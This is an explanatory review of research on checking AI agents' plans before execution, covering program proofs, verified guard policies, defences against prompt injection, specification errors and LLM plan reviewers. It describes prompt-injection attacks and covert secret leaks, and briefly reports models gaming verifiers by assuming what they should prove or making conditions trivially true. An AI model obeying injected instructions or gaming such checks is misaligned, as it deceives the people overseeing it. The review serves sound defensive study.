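A loop over a list of unknown length has no fixed number of paths to count. A program verifier deals with this by proving a loop invariant, a statement that stays true however many times the loop runs. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, is a common choice for such work. Here is a simplified refund plan in Dafny, in which adding an amount to the total stands for paying it:

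```
method Refund(amounts: seq<nat>, limit: nat) returns (total: nat)
  ensures total <= limit
{
  total := 0;
  var i: nat := 0;
  while i < |amounts|
    invariant total <= limit
  {
    if total + amounts[i] <= limit {
      total := total + amounts[i];
    }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The "ensures" line gives the property to prove, which is that the agent never pays out more than the limit. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), Dafny must prove that the invariant holds before the first pass, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the final result once the loop has ended. In this plan, the total starts at zero, which can't exceed the limit. Each pass pays a refund only if the new total stays within the limit. When the loop ends, the invariant is the same as the "ensures" property. Dafny sends these three conditions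 to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true at once. For 30 customers there are up to 1.07 billion combinations of paid and skipped refunds. The proof covers all of them, and it would also cover a million customers.

Finding the invariant is the hard part. No algorithm can always do it, but a language model can guess, and a wrong guess is harmless because the verifier rejects it. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gave models up to 20 attempts at each problem and returned the verifier's error messages after every failure. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system restored the missing invariants and other hints in 725 of 782 programs (92.7%). Writing both the program and its proof was harder. The system succeeded on 56.4% of 250 competition problems and 28% of the hardest 50, while GPT-5.5 with a single attempt succeeded on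 11.6% of the 250. Newer models would probably do better.

The team also had to guard against cheating. Its system rejects any program that assumes what it should prove, and a second model checks for subtler tricks, such as redefining a condition so that it is always true.

Even a genuine proof covers only what is in the specification. Of the 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems, only 38 passed the competition's own tests. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, because the specifications didn't limit either. Similarly, a proof that refunds stay within a limit doesn't show that customers will get their money this week.

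Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula built a chatbot that hides Dafny from the user (*Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation*, 2025). The user describes a program in English. The model writes a formal specification, explains it in English, and revises it with the user until the user agrees. The model then writes the program and its proof, and Dafny translates the result into Python.

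In a demonstration, the team asked for a number sequence in which each term is the sum of the previous three, but deliberately typed n − 4 instead of n − 3. This left one term undefined. The model apparently invented a value for it, and the altered specification then passed Dafny's checks. The English summary mentioned the extra value, so the user could spot the mistake. Otherwise the chatbot would have gone on to prove a program correct for the wrong sequence.

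On 164 standard programming tasks, this chatbot produced a verified program for 144, and 127 of those (77% of all tasks) passed every test. The same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 86% when it wrote Python directly. Using direct Python whenever verification failed would have raised the chatbot's score to about 88%, only slightly better than writing Python directly for every task.

These results all concern ordinary programs. An agent's plan is harder to verify in one respect, because its steps call outside services. Breen and colleagues don't let their models assume that outside code behaves as described. Verifying a refund plan requires that assumption, because Dafny can't inspect the bank's payment system.

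### Proving the guard instead of the plan

One can also verify the guard that will check the plan's actions, rather than prove the plan itself. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) does this with a policy, a short Python function that receives the details of a proposed action and returns "allow" or "deny". A user might ask, for example, that the agent never send email to anyone outside the company.

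VeriGuard prepares the policy before the agent starts. A language model drafts the policy function and a list of conditions it must satisfy. The system then looks for ambiguities in the request and asks the user to resolve them, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. It generates tests and revises the function until it passes them. Finally, Nagini, a verifier for Python, tries to prove that the policy p meets its conditions, written in Hoare's notation as {C_pre} p {C_post}. If the proof fails, the system revises the policy.

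This suits agents that make up their plans as they go, because the policy can check any action when it comes up. But the proof covers only the function. It doesn't show that the conditions express what the user meant, that the agent will complete its task, or that the policy's inputs are right. During the run, a language model reads the agent's messages and fills in details such as the recipient's address. If it fills in the wrong address, even a correct policy will check the wrong email.

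Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 51.9% of the time without a defence and never with VeriGuard, and the share of tasks completed rose from 42.1% to 63.3%. A simpler guard, in which a language model judged whether each action broke the policy, also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 40.2% of tasks.

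It is unclear how much the proof contributed. When the team added the stages one at a time, the first draft of the policy cut the success rate of attacks from 53.5% to about 10%. Validation and testing then cut the rate to zero, before the Nagini proof stage. Any extra protection from the proof would be against attacks that aren't in this benchmark.

### Writing the plan before reading the data

Some unknown inputs are hostile. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page, and the agent follows them when it reads the text. If the agent can rewrite its plan after reading, an earlier check of the plan gives little assurance about what the agent will do.

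In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, one language model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no access to tools, then reads the untrusted text and extracts the values the plan needs. An instruction injected into that text can therefore change a value but can't add a step.

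*CaMeLoT* illustrates this with a plan in which the agent reads the messages in a chat channel, uses the second model to find Bob's email address in them, and sends Bob the time of a meeting. An attacker who posts a false address can't make the agent do anything outside the plan, but will receive the message meant for Bob.

To stop this, CaMeL labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. A value computed from two others inherits the sources of both, and only people who may read both may read the result. For example, if Alice and Bob may read a contract, and Bob and Carol may read an email, only Bob may read a summary of the two. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines these labels precisely in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. CaMeL checks the labels just before each tool call, so it may find a problem only near the end of a long task.

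*CaMeLoT* moves part of this test ahead of the run. It ranks sources from most to least trusted: values written into the plan itself, the user's request, outside tools, and the output of the second model. A computed value takes the rank of its least trusted ingredient. Bob's address comes from the second model, so it has the lowest rank. The plan therefore breaks this rule:

AG(call_send_direct_msg → recipient_trusted)

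AG means "in every state on every path". The formula is written in computation tree logic, a logic related to LTL that can distinguish what happens on all paths from what happens on some. The checker rejects the plan before the agent opens any messages. The planning model could then try looking up Bob's address in a trusted staff directory. But if the address appears only in the chat, no plan can pass, even if the message is genuine.

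Loops cause false alarms too. CaMeL's restricted Python rules out the most general kind of loop. *CaMeLoT* models the others as free to repeat or end after each pass. This keeps the model finite and includes every real run, but also some impossible ones. Suppose a rule requires a confirmation before a machine is disconnected, and a plan confirms each alert in a list and then disconnects the machine. The model includes a run in which the loop makes no passes, so the plan fails the check even if the list is never empty.

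In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) quote a completion rate of 67% for CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under attack. They blame many of the failures on treating all untrusted data as equally risky. They also note that CaMeL trusts the user's request, which an attacker may have influenced through phishing. A program can also leak a secret without sending it. If a loop contacts a website once for each unit of a secret number, anyone who can count the visits learns the number.

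Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, protect secrets with a compiler, the program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The agent writes its actions in the language Scala, and secret data stays in a sealed container. The agent can supply functions to work on the contents, but the compiler rejects any function with access to files, the network or anything else outside. For example, it accepts a function that shortens a secret document but rejects one that copies the document to a file. This guarantee holds for every possible input and doesn't depend on an honest model or user, because a malicious model's code also has to compile. The agent can submit its program piece by piece, so it doesn't need a complete plan at the start. But the compiler enforces only limits on access and the flow of information, so it would not detect a refund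 to the wrong customer.

### How long a plan can current systems check?

The review by Dantas and colleagues suggests that there is still little research on this question. Of the 15 studies it counts as checking before execution, seven deal with agents' or robots' plans, workflows or policies. Of the other eight, five only translate English into formulas and three verify ordinary programs.

The review reports that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, but one of its tables bases this range on a single study, in which Ramani and colleagues checked PlanBench plans. The range reflects what researchers have tried, not a hard limit. VAL has validated a fixed plan of 1,729 steps, and the refund proof covers a loop of any length. The number of facts a rule depends on, and the ways they can combine, matter more than the number of actions. But none of the 38 studies applied model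 checking to a realistic long task, such as fixing a bug in a large software project, where a plan may involve hundreds of actions.

Papers published since the review's main search in May 2026 offer only indirect evidence of progress in checking longer plans. *AgentFlow* shows that automatic analysis can cover thousands of real programs, but that analysis looks for risky data flows and doesn't prove that a long plan follows a rule.

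Dantas and colleagues also graded the evidence for the field's nine principal claims using GRADE, a system from medicine. They rated none "High", two "Moderate" and seven "Very Low", which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. The two "Moderate" claims are that none of 16 tested agents scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark, and that language models write grammatically valid temporal logic more than 90% of the time. Neither is evidence that checking plans in advance prevents harm. The claim that Agentproof finds structural defects in under a second was rated "Very Low" because it rests on one small study.

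These grades may even be too high. Observational studies normally start at "Low" under GRADE, but Dantas and colleagues started every claim at "High", and they suggest that stricter readers lower each grade by one level. A single reviewer selected the studies, and a later check found 11 relevant papers that the review had left out, so its count of 15 probably understates how much work exists on checking plans in advance.

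## Where do the rules and the model of the world come from?

Every check described so far takes the action model and the rules as given. Someone has to write them, and if they are wrong, a correct proof gives false assurance. This may be worse than having no proof, because people are likely to watch a verified plan less closely.

### Four faults that a proof can't reveal

The table below shows how this can happen with the laboratory robot. In each row, the checker works perfectly but still passes a bad plan.

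| Fault | Example | Bad plan that passes |
|---|---|---|
| A missing rule | Nobody writes down that the heater must be off at the end. | The robot heats the sample and stops, leaving the heater on. |
| A rule that says something else | An engineer writes that rule as F(¬heater_on). | The same plan passes, because the heater is off at the start. |
| A wrong action effect | In the model, the sample gets hot as soon as the heater comes on. In reality this takes ten minutes. | The robot switches the heater off after one second. |
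| A fact left out of the model | The model doesn't record whether the sample tube is sealed. | The robot heats a sealed tube, which may burst. |

The engineer should have written F(G ¬heater_on). A reviewer may notice a wrong formula or effect, but a missing rule or fact is harder to catch because every line that was written may be correct.

Language models make such errors when they write formal models of real software. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells verification, describe a model of ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers by having them vote. The real program replaces a server's old vote with its new one, but the formal model kept both, so it had a wrong action effect. Researchers also asked Claude to model Etcd, a database that uses a published voting method called Raft. Claude more or less reproduced the specification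 from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. On the benchmark that produced the Etcd example, leading language models scored nearly 100% for valid syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

A rule can also be true only because it never applies to anything. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from FaithformBench, a test of programs that translate mathematics into formal statements. The test includes the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). One program added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the translated claim is trivially provable.

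The same thing can happen with a plan. Suppose a company's rule is G(large_refund → approved), but no action in the model ever makes "large_refund" true, so every plan passes. A simple precaution is to give the checker a few plans known to be bad and confirm that it rejects them. This would also have exposed the engineer's mistake with F(¬heater_on).

### Can language models translate ordinary language?

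The best-known evidence on translation comes from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 145,918 pairs, each containing an English description of a planning problem and the correct PDDL version. The language model receives the domain file and must write the task file, including the goal.

Earlier studies often accepted a translation if a planner could solve it, but this is a weak test. If a user asks a robot to move two balls and the task file mentions only one, a planner will still find a plan, and the plan will pass VAL's check. Zuo and colleagues instead compare each translation with the correct version. Their algorithm turns both into graphs that link objects to the facts about them. It then adds any goal facts that the descriptions imply but don't state, and tests whether the two graphs match.

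GPT-4o's translations were valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases and solvable in 94.4%, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best model in the study, a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that the team trained for the task, reached 34.2%. Models often made the less serious mistake of adding object types that the domain file didn't define, and accuracy rose considerably when the team ignored these additions.

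Dantas and colleagues still cite these figures as evidence that specification is the bottleneck in making agents safe, but newer models do better. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave models up to three attempts at about 60 Planetarium problems, with feedback from automatic checks after each failure.

| Model | Right meaning, no worked example | Right meaning, one worked example |
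|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

The feedback explains little of this for the stronger models, since at least 93% of their first attempts were already right. The problems were probably easier than the original ones. They averaged about 18 facts in the domains used for this comparison, while about four-fifths of the problems in the full Planetarium collection have more than 40. But GPT-4.1-mini did poorly on the same problems, so most of the improvement must come from better models.

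Results were less clear on problems involving time and quantities, such as fuel. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 produced task files that passed all the automatic checks at least 93% of the time, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference file. That comparison also rejects files with harmless differences in how the problem is written, so the true accuracy is higher than those figures, but nobody has measured it.

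Having a second language model review the translation did not solve the problem. Rosa and colleagues compared a reviewing model's verdicts with human judgement in 24 cases, and the two agreed in only 13. The reviewer approved three of the seven unfaithful translations and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. In the main experiments the reviewer was GPT-4.1-mini, so a stronger model might do much better. Revising a translation until it passes can also make it worse. In one set of problems, GPT-4.1-mini's match with the reference files fell from 67% to 57% after it responded to feedback.

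The English in these benchmarks is already close to PDDL. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, used less tidy language. They collected 90 goals for video game testing and other planning problems from employees of their company, most of whom had never used PDDL. Half of the goals could not be expressed with the facts in the domain file, so the right response to those was to refuse. Six models from 2025 gave the right response for 92% to 96% of the goals.

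The most worrying errors involved goals that were impossible to express. Each model translated two to four of these anyway, so a checker would test the plan against a goal that the user never set. Such errors were more common before Balyo and colleagues explained in the prompt why a goal might be impossible to express.

Both studies give the language model an action model that already exists. The evidence is weaker when a language model has to write the action model or the safety rules itself. The 46% score for models of real software is one reason for caution. Tolmach and Klaus cite another study in which an agent got 89.5% of graduate-level mathematical statements to compile, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

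### Helping people say what they mean

Even a perfect translator can't recover something the user left out. Several tools therefore bring the user into the process.

One approach is to break a requirement into parts. *nl2spec* (2023) describes a tool in which a language model links each phrase of a requirement to a fragment of a temporal logic formula. The user can add, edit or delete these links without rewriting the whole formula. Suppose a company requires an agent to get approval before each payment and notify the customer afterwards. The tool might translate "approval before each payment" as ¬payment U approval, which blocks payments only until the first approval. To spot this mistake, the user has to understand the fragment, but they can then correct it without changing the part about notifying the customer.

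Another approach is to ask questions about unclear requirements. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that can refer to seconds and measured quantities. In STL, G[0,30] means "throughout the next 30 seconds" and F[0,30] means "at some point in the next 30 seconds". The system looks for requirements that are vague, meaning they lack a detail, or ambiguous, meaning they have several plausible readings.

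Suppose a user writes that if signal x₁ rises above 0.2 at any time from 10 to 150 seconds, signal x₂ must decrease for the next 30 seconds. A language model trained to detect vagueness notices that the size of the decrease is missing. The system asks for it, the user answers "0.5", and the system rewrites the requirement and checks it again. Once nothing is missing, a second detector looks for ambiguity. To work out what to ask, the system writes several candidate formulas, translates them back into English and compares them with the original. Here the question is when the 30 seconds begin, and the user says that they begin when x₁ first exceeds 0.2. The system then produces this formula:

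F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)

The formula in this example, which comes from the paper itself, appears to be wrong. Both time windows count from the start of the run, so if x₁ crosses 0.2 at 100 seconds, the formula restricts x₂ only during the first 30 seconds, not after the crossing. It also replaces a decrease of 0.5 with an upper limit of 0.5. The errors arose after the user had answered both questions sensibly.

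On two benchmarks, the system's formulas agreed with the correct ones on 83% and 85% of sampled runs, compared with 70% and 74% for the best earlier system. The people who answered its questions were researchers and graduate students with at least three years' experience with STL, so ordinary users would probably do worse.

Simply telling a language model to ask questions is less reliable. When Fang and colleagues tried this with five general-purpose models from 2025 or earlier, all five wrote more accurate formulas on one benchmark and slightly less accurate ones on the other. The models noticed ambiguity with only 43% to 55% accuracy, compared with 72% for computer science students with brief training and 93% for the specially trained detector.

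A third tool, PICK, avoids showing people formulas. Prasad, Austen and colleagues built and tested it in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. PICK starts with several candidate rules, for example from different language models. It then computes concrete cases on which the candidates disagree, and the user accepts or rejects each one. PICK normally drops a candidate after two answers contradict it, so one mistaken answer doesn't decide the outcome.

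For the heating robot, two candidates might be the similar formulas G(heater_on → lid_closed) and ¬heater_on U lid_closed. Users can help choose between them without working out how they differ, by judging a run in which the robot closes the lid, opens it again and turns on the heater. Only the second formula allows this run, so a user who rejects the run gives evidence against that formula.

Prasad and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of formal language. For rules about who may open or edit a file, people who judged examples were right 60% to 70% of the time, compared with 40% to 46% for people who chose directly from a list of candidates, although the difference was not statistically significant on every problem. In a task about text patterns for dates, none of the candidates was correct. About two-thirds of those who judged examples rejected every candidate, compared with 26%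 of those who only saw the list.

For LTL, 56% of novices' answers were correct, compared with 43% and 44% for trained people in two earlier studies. The comparison favors the novices because the right formula was always among their candidates, while the trained people had to write formulas themselves. Most of the difference came from one of the three problems.

These results favour examples over formulas, but an error rate of 30% to 40% is still far too high for a rule that protects people or money. The method also relies on differences between the candidates, so if they all omit the same rule, no example will expose the omission unless the user happens to notice it.

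### Writing rules once

Having an expert write a rule or a model is easiest to justify when many plans will use it. In Balyo and colleagues' approach, an expert writes a model of each video game once and changes it only when the game changes substantially. The starting state comes directly from the game, and a language model translates only the goal of each test. One model can serve hundreds of tests, which gives many chances to find any errors in it.

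If the agent's actions are calls to software, engineers can also test the formal model against that software. Tolmach and Klaus recommend running both on the same generated inputs and comparing the results, which would probably have caught the error in the ZooKeeper model. They also prefer to derive the model from the program's code with a fixed set of translation rules rather than with a language model. If a rule is wrong, correcting it fixes every model derived with it.

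Neither method helps with missing rules, because a program's owners may want things that can't be worked out from its code. Experts have to work out those rules, which takes time. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, has a complete proof that its 8,700 lines of code match its specification. According to Tolmach and Klaus, the specification took years of work before any of the proofs mattered.

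### What temporal logic can't express

Some requirements don't fit into temporal logic even when everyone agrees on what they mean. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, Wayne (2026) lists several that can't be checked with TLA+, a specification language based on temporal logic that engineers use to design distributed systems. Wayne teaches TLA+ and wrote the list in response to claims that TLA+ would make software written by AI agents reliable. Some of the limits are specific to TLA+, and others apply to temporal logic in general.

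| Requirement | Example for an agent | Where it can be expressed |
|---|---|---|
| An idea nobody has made precise | The agent's emails are polite. | Nowhere: no formal method can check it. |
| A limit on the number of steps | The heater goes off within ten steps of an alarm. | Not directly in TLA+, but LTL can do it by repeating X. |
| A limit in real time | The valve closes within two seconds. | Not directly in TLA+ or LTL, but STL can do it. |
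| Something remains possible | Until the parcel ships, the customer can still cancel. | Not in TLA+ or LTL, but computation tree logic can do it. |
| A comparison between runs | A loan decision doesn't depend on the applicant's name. | Not directly in any of these logics. |
| A statistic | 95% of requests get a reply within five seconds. | Not directly in any of these logics. |

Some security and fairness rules can be checked only by comparing runs. For example, no single run can show that a loan decision depends on the applicant's name. Proving it requires two applications that differ only in the name and lead to different decisions. Computer scientists call a rule about how runs compare a hyperproperty. Many secrecy rules are of this type, such as a ban on leaking a secret number through the number of visits to a website. To detect that leak, a checker has to compare runs with different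 secrets.

Engineers can work around some of these limits. They can add a variable that records the history of the run, so that a rule about several steps becomes a rule about one state. For some hyperproperties, they can build a model that contains two copies of the system, run them side by side and write a rule that compares them, though this makes the model much larger. No such method helps with politeness. Engineers usually substitute a narrower rule, such as a list of banned words, but a proof that the emails follow that rule shows little about whether they are polite.

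Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental and not just practical. One argument is that even simple forms of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because SAT solvers routinely solve very large cases of a problem that is also NP-complete. Faster solvers won't remove the difficulty of defining politeness, which is of a different kind.

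### How far can proof reach into the physical and social world?

Some researchers hope to extend proof from software to AI systems that act in the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a paper led by David Dalrymple, sets out the best-known version of this idea. It proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which has the same three-part structure as a plan check but on a much larger scale. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states what must not happen, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in that model.

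The world model only has to cover the effects that are relevant to the specification and, if feasible, should include too many possibilities rather than too few. To check a rule that a chamber stays below 60°C, the model needs an upper limit on how fast the heater can warm the chamber, but not the chemistry of the sample. The proposal also allows a set of world models, or a probability distribution over them, so that the guarantee can include uncertainty about the world.

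Doubt about the model can easily matter more than the strength of the proof. Suppose a proof shows that the risk of harm is at most ε if the model is right, and the model has a probability δ of being wrong. The real-world risk is then at most ε + δ. If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a hundred, this bound is about one in a hundred, and a stronger proof would hardly lower it. Adding more possible worlds to the model reduces δ but makes the proof harder to find.

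In the same year, Andrew Dickson argued in the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such guarantees are mostly out of reach. In Dickson's view, physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which a proof could start, and even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes a similar point about a proposal that depends on modelling human biology. The speaker compares it to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and notes that the function of much human RNA is still unknown. The speaker supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

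In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one defender replies that the theoretical limits on verifying arbitrary programs don't matter much, because people can design systems to be verifiable. The restricted planning languages in the previous section follow this principle. Another FAR.AI talk, *Provably Safe AI*, gives a small example. The speaker's team trained a neural network to add numbers, automatically extracted the method it had learned as Python code, and used Dafny to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly. The speaker thinks it should be illegal to sell a highly capable AI without quantitative safety bounds, as it is to sell drugs without them.

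The defender in the comments also expected AI to prove theorems at a human PhD level by 2026, and this to lead to many new applications in safety. The prediction about theorems was right, but it doesn't answer Dickson's objection, which is about models and measurements. Tolmach and Klaus observe that as proofs become easier to produce, specification and modelling become the bottleneck. Another commenter, who is enthusiastic about attaching proofs to software, still found the proposals that Dickson criticises wildly unrealistic.

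Much of the dispute is about which rules people want to prove. Including extra possibilities in the model works well for a heater, because an upper limit on its power is easy to find and still leaves the robot plenty to do. It works badly for people, because a cautious model of how someone might react to an email would have to include almost anything. Under a rule that an email must never cause harm, the check would be sound but useless, since no email could pass. A rule that the email goes only to approved addresses is easy to prove, but it covers much less of what people care about. Similarly, a vehicle's brakes are much easier to model than the behavior of other drivers.

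The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding an attempt to build such guarantees. Its original plan for the Safeguarded AI programme was to combine scientific world models with proofs in a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA hoped for guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. One part of the programme would build the mathematical tools, a second would use advanced AI to help experts model the world and to train verifiable systems, and a third would apply the results.

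The programme has since changed direction. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), the programme's director described abandoning the selection process for the second part. The work on mathematical tools would expand beyond controlling physical systems to include software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents. ARIA later announced on its *Safeguarded AI* page that applications would focus mainly on cybersecurity, as Dalrymple's leadership of the programme ended.

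These changes shift the emphasis to software, where engineers can derive a model from the code and test it with few resources. The programme still covers the physical world, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* keeps the goal of control systems with quantitative guarantees. It now divides the work into long-term foundational research and projects that apply existing methods to important practical problems.

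## What can be learned without a proof?

A proof needs a precise rule and a formal model, and many plans have neither. Developers can still have a second language model read the plan, run it in a simulator under sampled conditions, or ask a person to review it. These checks can catch hazards that nobody wrote a rule for. For example, a reviewer who knows that sealed tubes can burst might stop the laboratory robot from heating one, even if the formal model doesn't include seals. But none of these checks is sound, so how much an approval can be trusted depends on how often the checker is wrong.

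### A second model as reviewer

In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) tested a loop of two language models on household tasks. The first model, the judge, reads the goal and the list of actions. It marks steps to remove, points out missing ones and gives its reasons. The second model, the planner, makes the changes, and the judge reads the new version. The loop ends when the judge flags no more problems, or after five rounds.

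The plans came from TEACh, a collection of household tasks that people carried out by controlling a simulated robot. The team took 100 episodes covering 15 kinds of task and labelled all 1,408 actions by hand. In this study, recall is the share of faulty actions that the judge flagged, and precision is the share of flagged actions that were faulty. The ranges in the last two columns cover four planners.

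| Judge | Recall, one pass | Precision, one pass | Recall, with revisions | Precision, with revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 80% | 93% | 85–90% | 80–91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% | 62–68% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% | 84–89% | 96–99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 85% | 75–81% | 89–93% |
| Fixed rules | 22% | 71% | – | – |

The paper's summary reports "up to 90% recall and 100% precision", but no single judge achieved both. GPT o4-mini reached 90% recall with 80% precision, while DeepSeek-R1 reached 100% precision but missed about a third of the faults. Gemini 2.5 had the best balance, with 89% recall and 99% precision when it was both judge and planner.

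These rates apply to single actions. If a plan has five faulty actions and the judge has an independent 89% chance of catching each one, it catches all five only about 56% of the time.

The study also reports that 96.5% of the sequences settled within three rounds. A sequence settles when the judge stops objecting, even if the plan is still wrong, so it would settle in the first round if the judge overlooked every fault.

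Most of the plan faults reported in the study are wasteful rather than dangerous, such as picking up a remote control during a cooking task. The judges tended to miss problems that depended on steps far apart in the plan. They also rejected some good steps. In one table-setting task, a judge removed the second "pick up plate" as a repetition, although it referred to a second plate. Deciding which actions are necessary is partly subjective, and Dantas and colleagues rate the study at high risk of bias. Because the original plans came from people, the study also provides little evidence of how well a judge finds language models' mistakes.

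*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) uses a formula in linear temporal logic to guide a language model's review of a plan. The system translates the user's instruction into the formula and then goes through the plan one action at a time. For each action, the model receives the facts named in the formula and up to five actions on either side. It then keeps, moves or removes the action, or inserts a missing step. In the paper's example of a plan for making tea, the system adds a missing tea bag and deletes a second "pour tea".

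The formula proves nothing about the plan, because no model checker tests the plan against it. For the instruction "Heat water, add tea, serve", the formula is F(heat_water) ∧ F(add_tea) ∧ F(serve). This requires all three steps but in no particular order, so a plan that serves the tea first would satisfy it. The formula also made little difference to the results. Grigorev and colleagues scored plans by their similarity to reference plans from VirtualHome, a simulated home, with 1 meaning identical. Removing the translation into LTL lowered the full system's score only from 0.183 to 0.178, while removing the language model's review lowered it to 0.072.

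A window of five worked best, with an F1 score of 0.65, compared with 0.58 for three and 0.54 for seven. But any fixed window misses some conflicts. If the laboratory robot opens the lid at step 3 and turns on the heater at step 15, a reviewer who sees five actions on either side never sees the two steps together.

The best version of VerifyLLM, which used a Claude model, still left out an average of about ten actions per plan that were in the human-written reference. The plans in the study came from very small models, so there was a lot to repair. The scoring also penalises a plan that does the job in a different but equally good way. The study therefore shows that a stronger reviewer brings plans closer to the reference, but it doesn't measure safety.

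### Why do the studies disagree?

*VerAct*, a paper by Nguyen on the website of the ICLR machine learning conference, reports that having language models verify their own actions lowered performance by 41%. The experiment covered 28,080 episodes with four language models, under rules such as medication limits and financial thresholds. Nguyen attributes the drop to confusion about time (62.9%) and errors in arithmetic (33.5%). In the VerAct system, a language model proposes each action, and a symbolic checker, which applies the rules exactly, decides whether to allow it. This design achieved 80.1% success with no rule violations, compared with 15.4% success for guardrails made by generating code.

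One reason for the disagreement is the kind of task. A model's general knowledge is useful for judging household plans, because no exact rule covers facts such as that making coffee doesn't require a potato. A medication limit is exact, and checking it takes careful bookkeeping. Suppose a patient may take at most 4 grams of a drug in any 24 hours, and a plan schedules 1 gram at 08:00, 12:00, 16:00 and 20:00, and another at 07:00 the next morning. Each calendar day is within the limit, but the five doses add up to 5 grams in 23 hours. A few lines of code would catch this every time, while a reader who adds up the doses day by day would miss it.

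The studies also measure different things. Hariharan and colleagues count correctly flagged actions, so a false alarm lowers precision by one point. When an agent must finish a task, a false alarm can block a necessary step and make the task fail.

The instructions to the reviewer matter too. Bohnet and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models that reviewed their own plans missed nearly all the invalid ones. Their own prompt spelled out each action's preconditions and worked well on block-stacking problems. A majority vote over five reviews brought the results close to those of the same loop with VAL as the reviewer. A smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, didn't improve on these problems, so good instructions seem to help only a model that can follow them.

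Newer models seem much better at following exact rules. GPT-5, for example, scored more than 99% on PlanBench's small problems. They can also write and run code for sums and dates. The 41% loss is therefore unlikely to be permanent, but nobody seems to have repeated Nguyen's comparison with the strongest models of late 2026. Some developers now train models specifically for review. *AgentDoG2* (2026) describes one that reads the history of a task and judges the next action before its outcome is known.

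*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 23 models on planning for robots, including a set of 1,044 hard tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a workable plan on only 0.4% of tasks, but its plans were dangerous on 28.7%. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was the safest model overall, yet 18.6% of its workable plans were still dangerous. In the paper's examples, the plan reaches its goal but includes an action that something in the situation makes unsafe. A good reviewer could find many such dangers in workable plans.

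### Testing a plan in simulation

Simulation tests a plan by running it instead of relying on a reader's opinion. Engineers use it before a Mars rover drives, and a dry run of a database change is similar. *PerceptTwin* (2026) describes a system that builds a simulated copy of a robot's surroundings and carries out the plan there. If an action's precondition fails, the simulator returns a fixed error message. A language model then compares the scene before and after the plan and labels the result unsafe, incorrect or correct. This comparison is meant to catch harmful plans that meet every precondition and reach the stated goal.

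*When in Doubt, Plan It Out* describes an agent that carries out a plan only if a simulation confirms that it is safe, feasible and complete. A small language model with 2 billion parameters proposes the plans. The system beat all the alternatives in the study on three versions of FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid of ice without falling into a hole. A simulator can reproduce this game exactly because its rules are completely known, but it can't match a real laboratory so closely.

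In the physical world, quantities such as the weight of a sample and the position of a gripper vary continuously. No simulator can try every combination, so engineers draw conditions at random and run the plan many times. Suppose it fails with probability p in each run. The chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, engineers look for the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

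(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 ⇒ p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 3.0. After 500 runs without a failure, the bound is 3/500, or 0.6%. A plan with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of 500-run tests.

| Upper bound on the failure rate | Runs needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.6% | about 500 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| one in a million | about 3 million |

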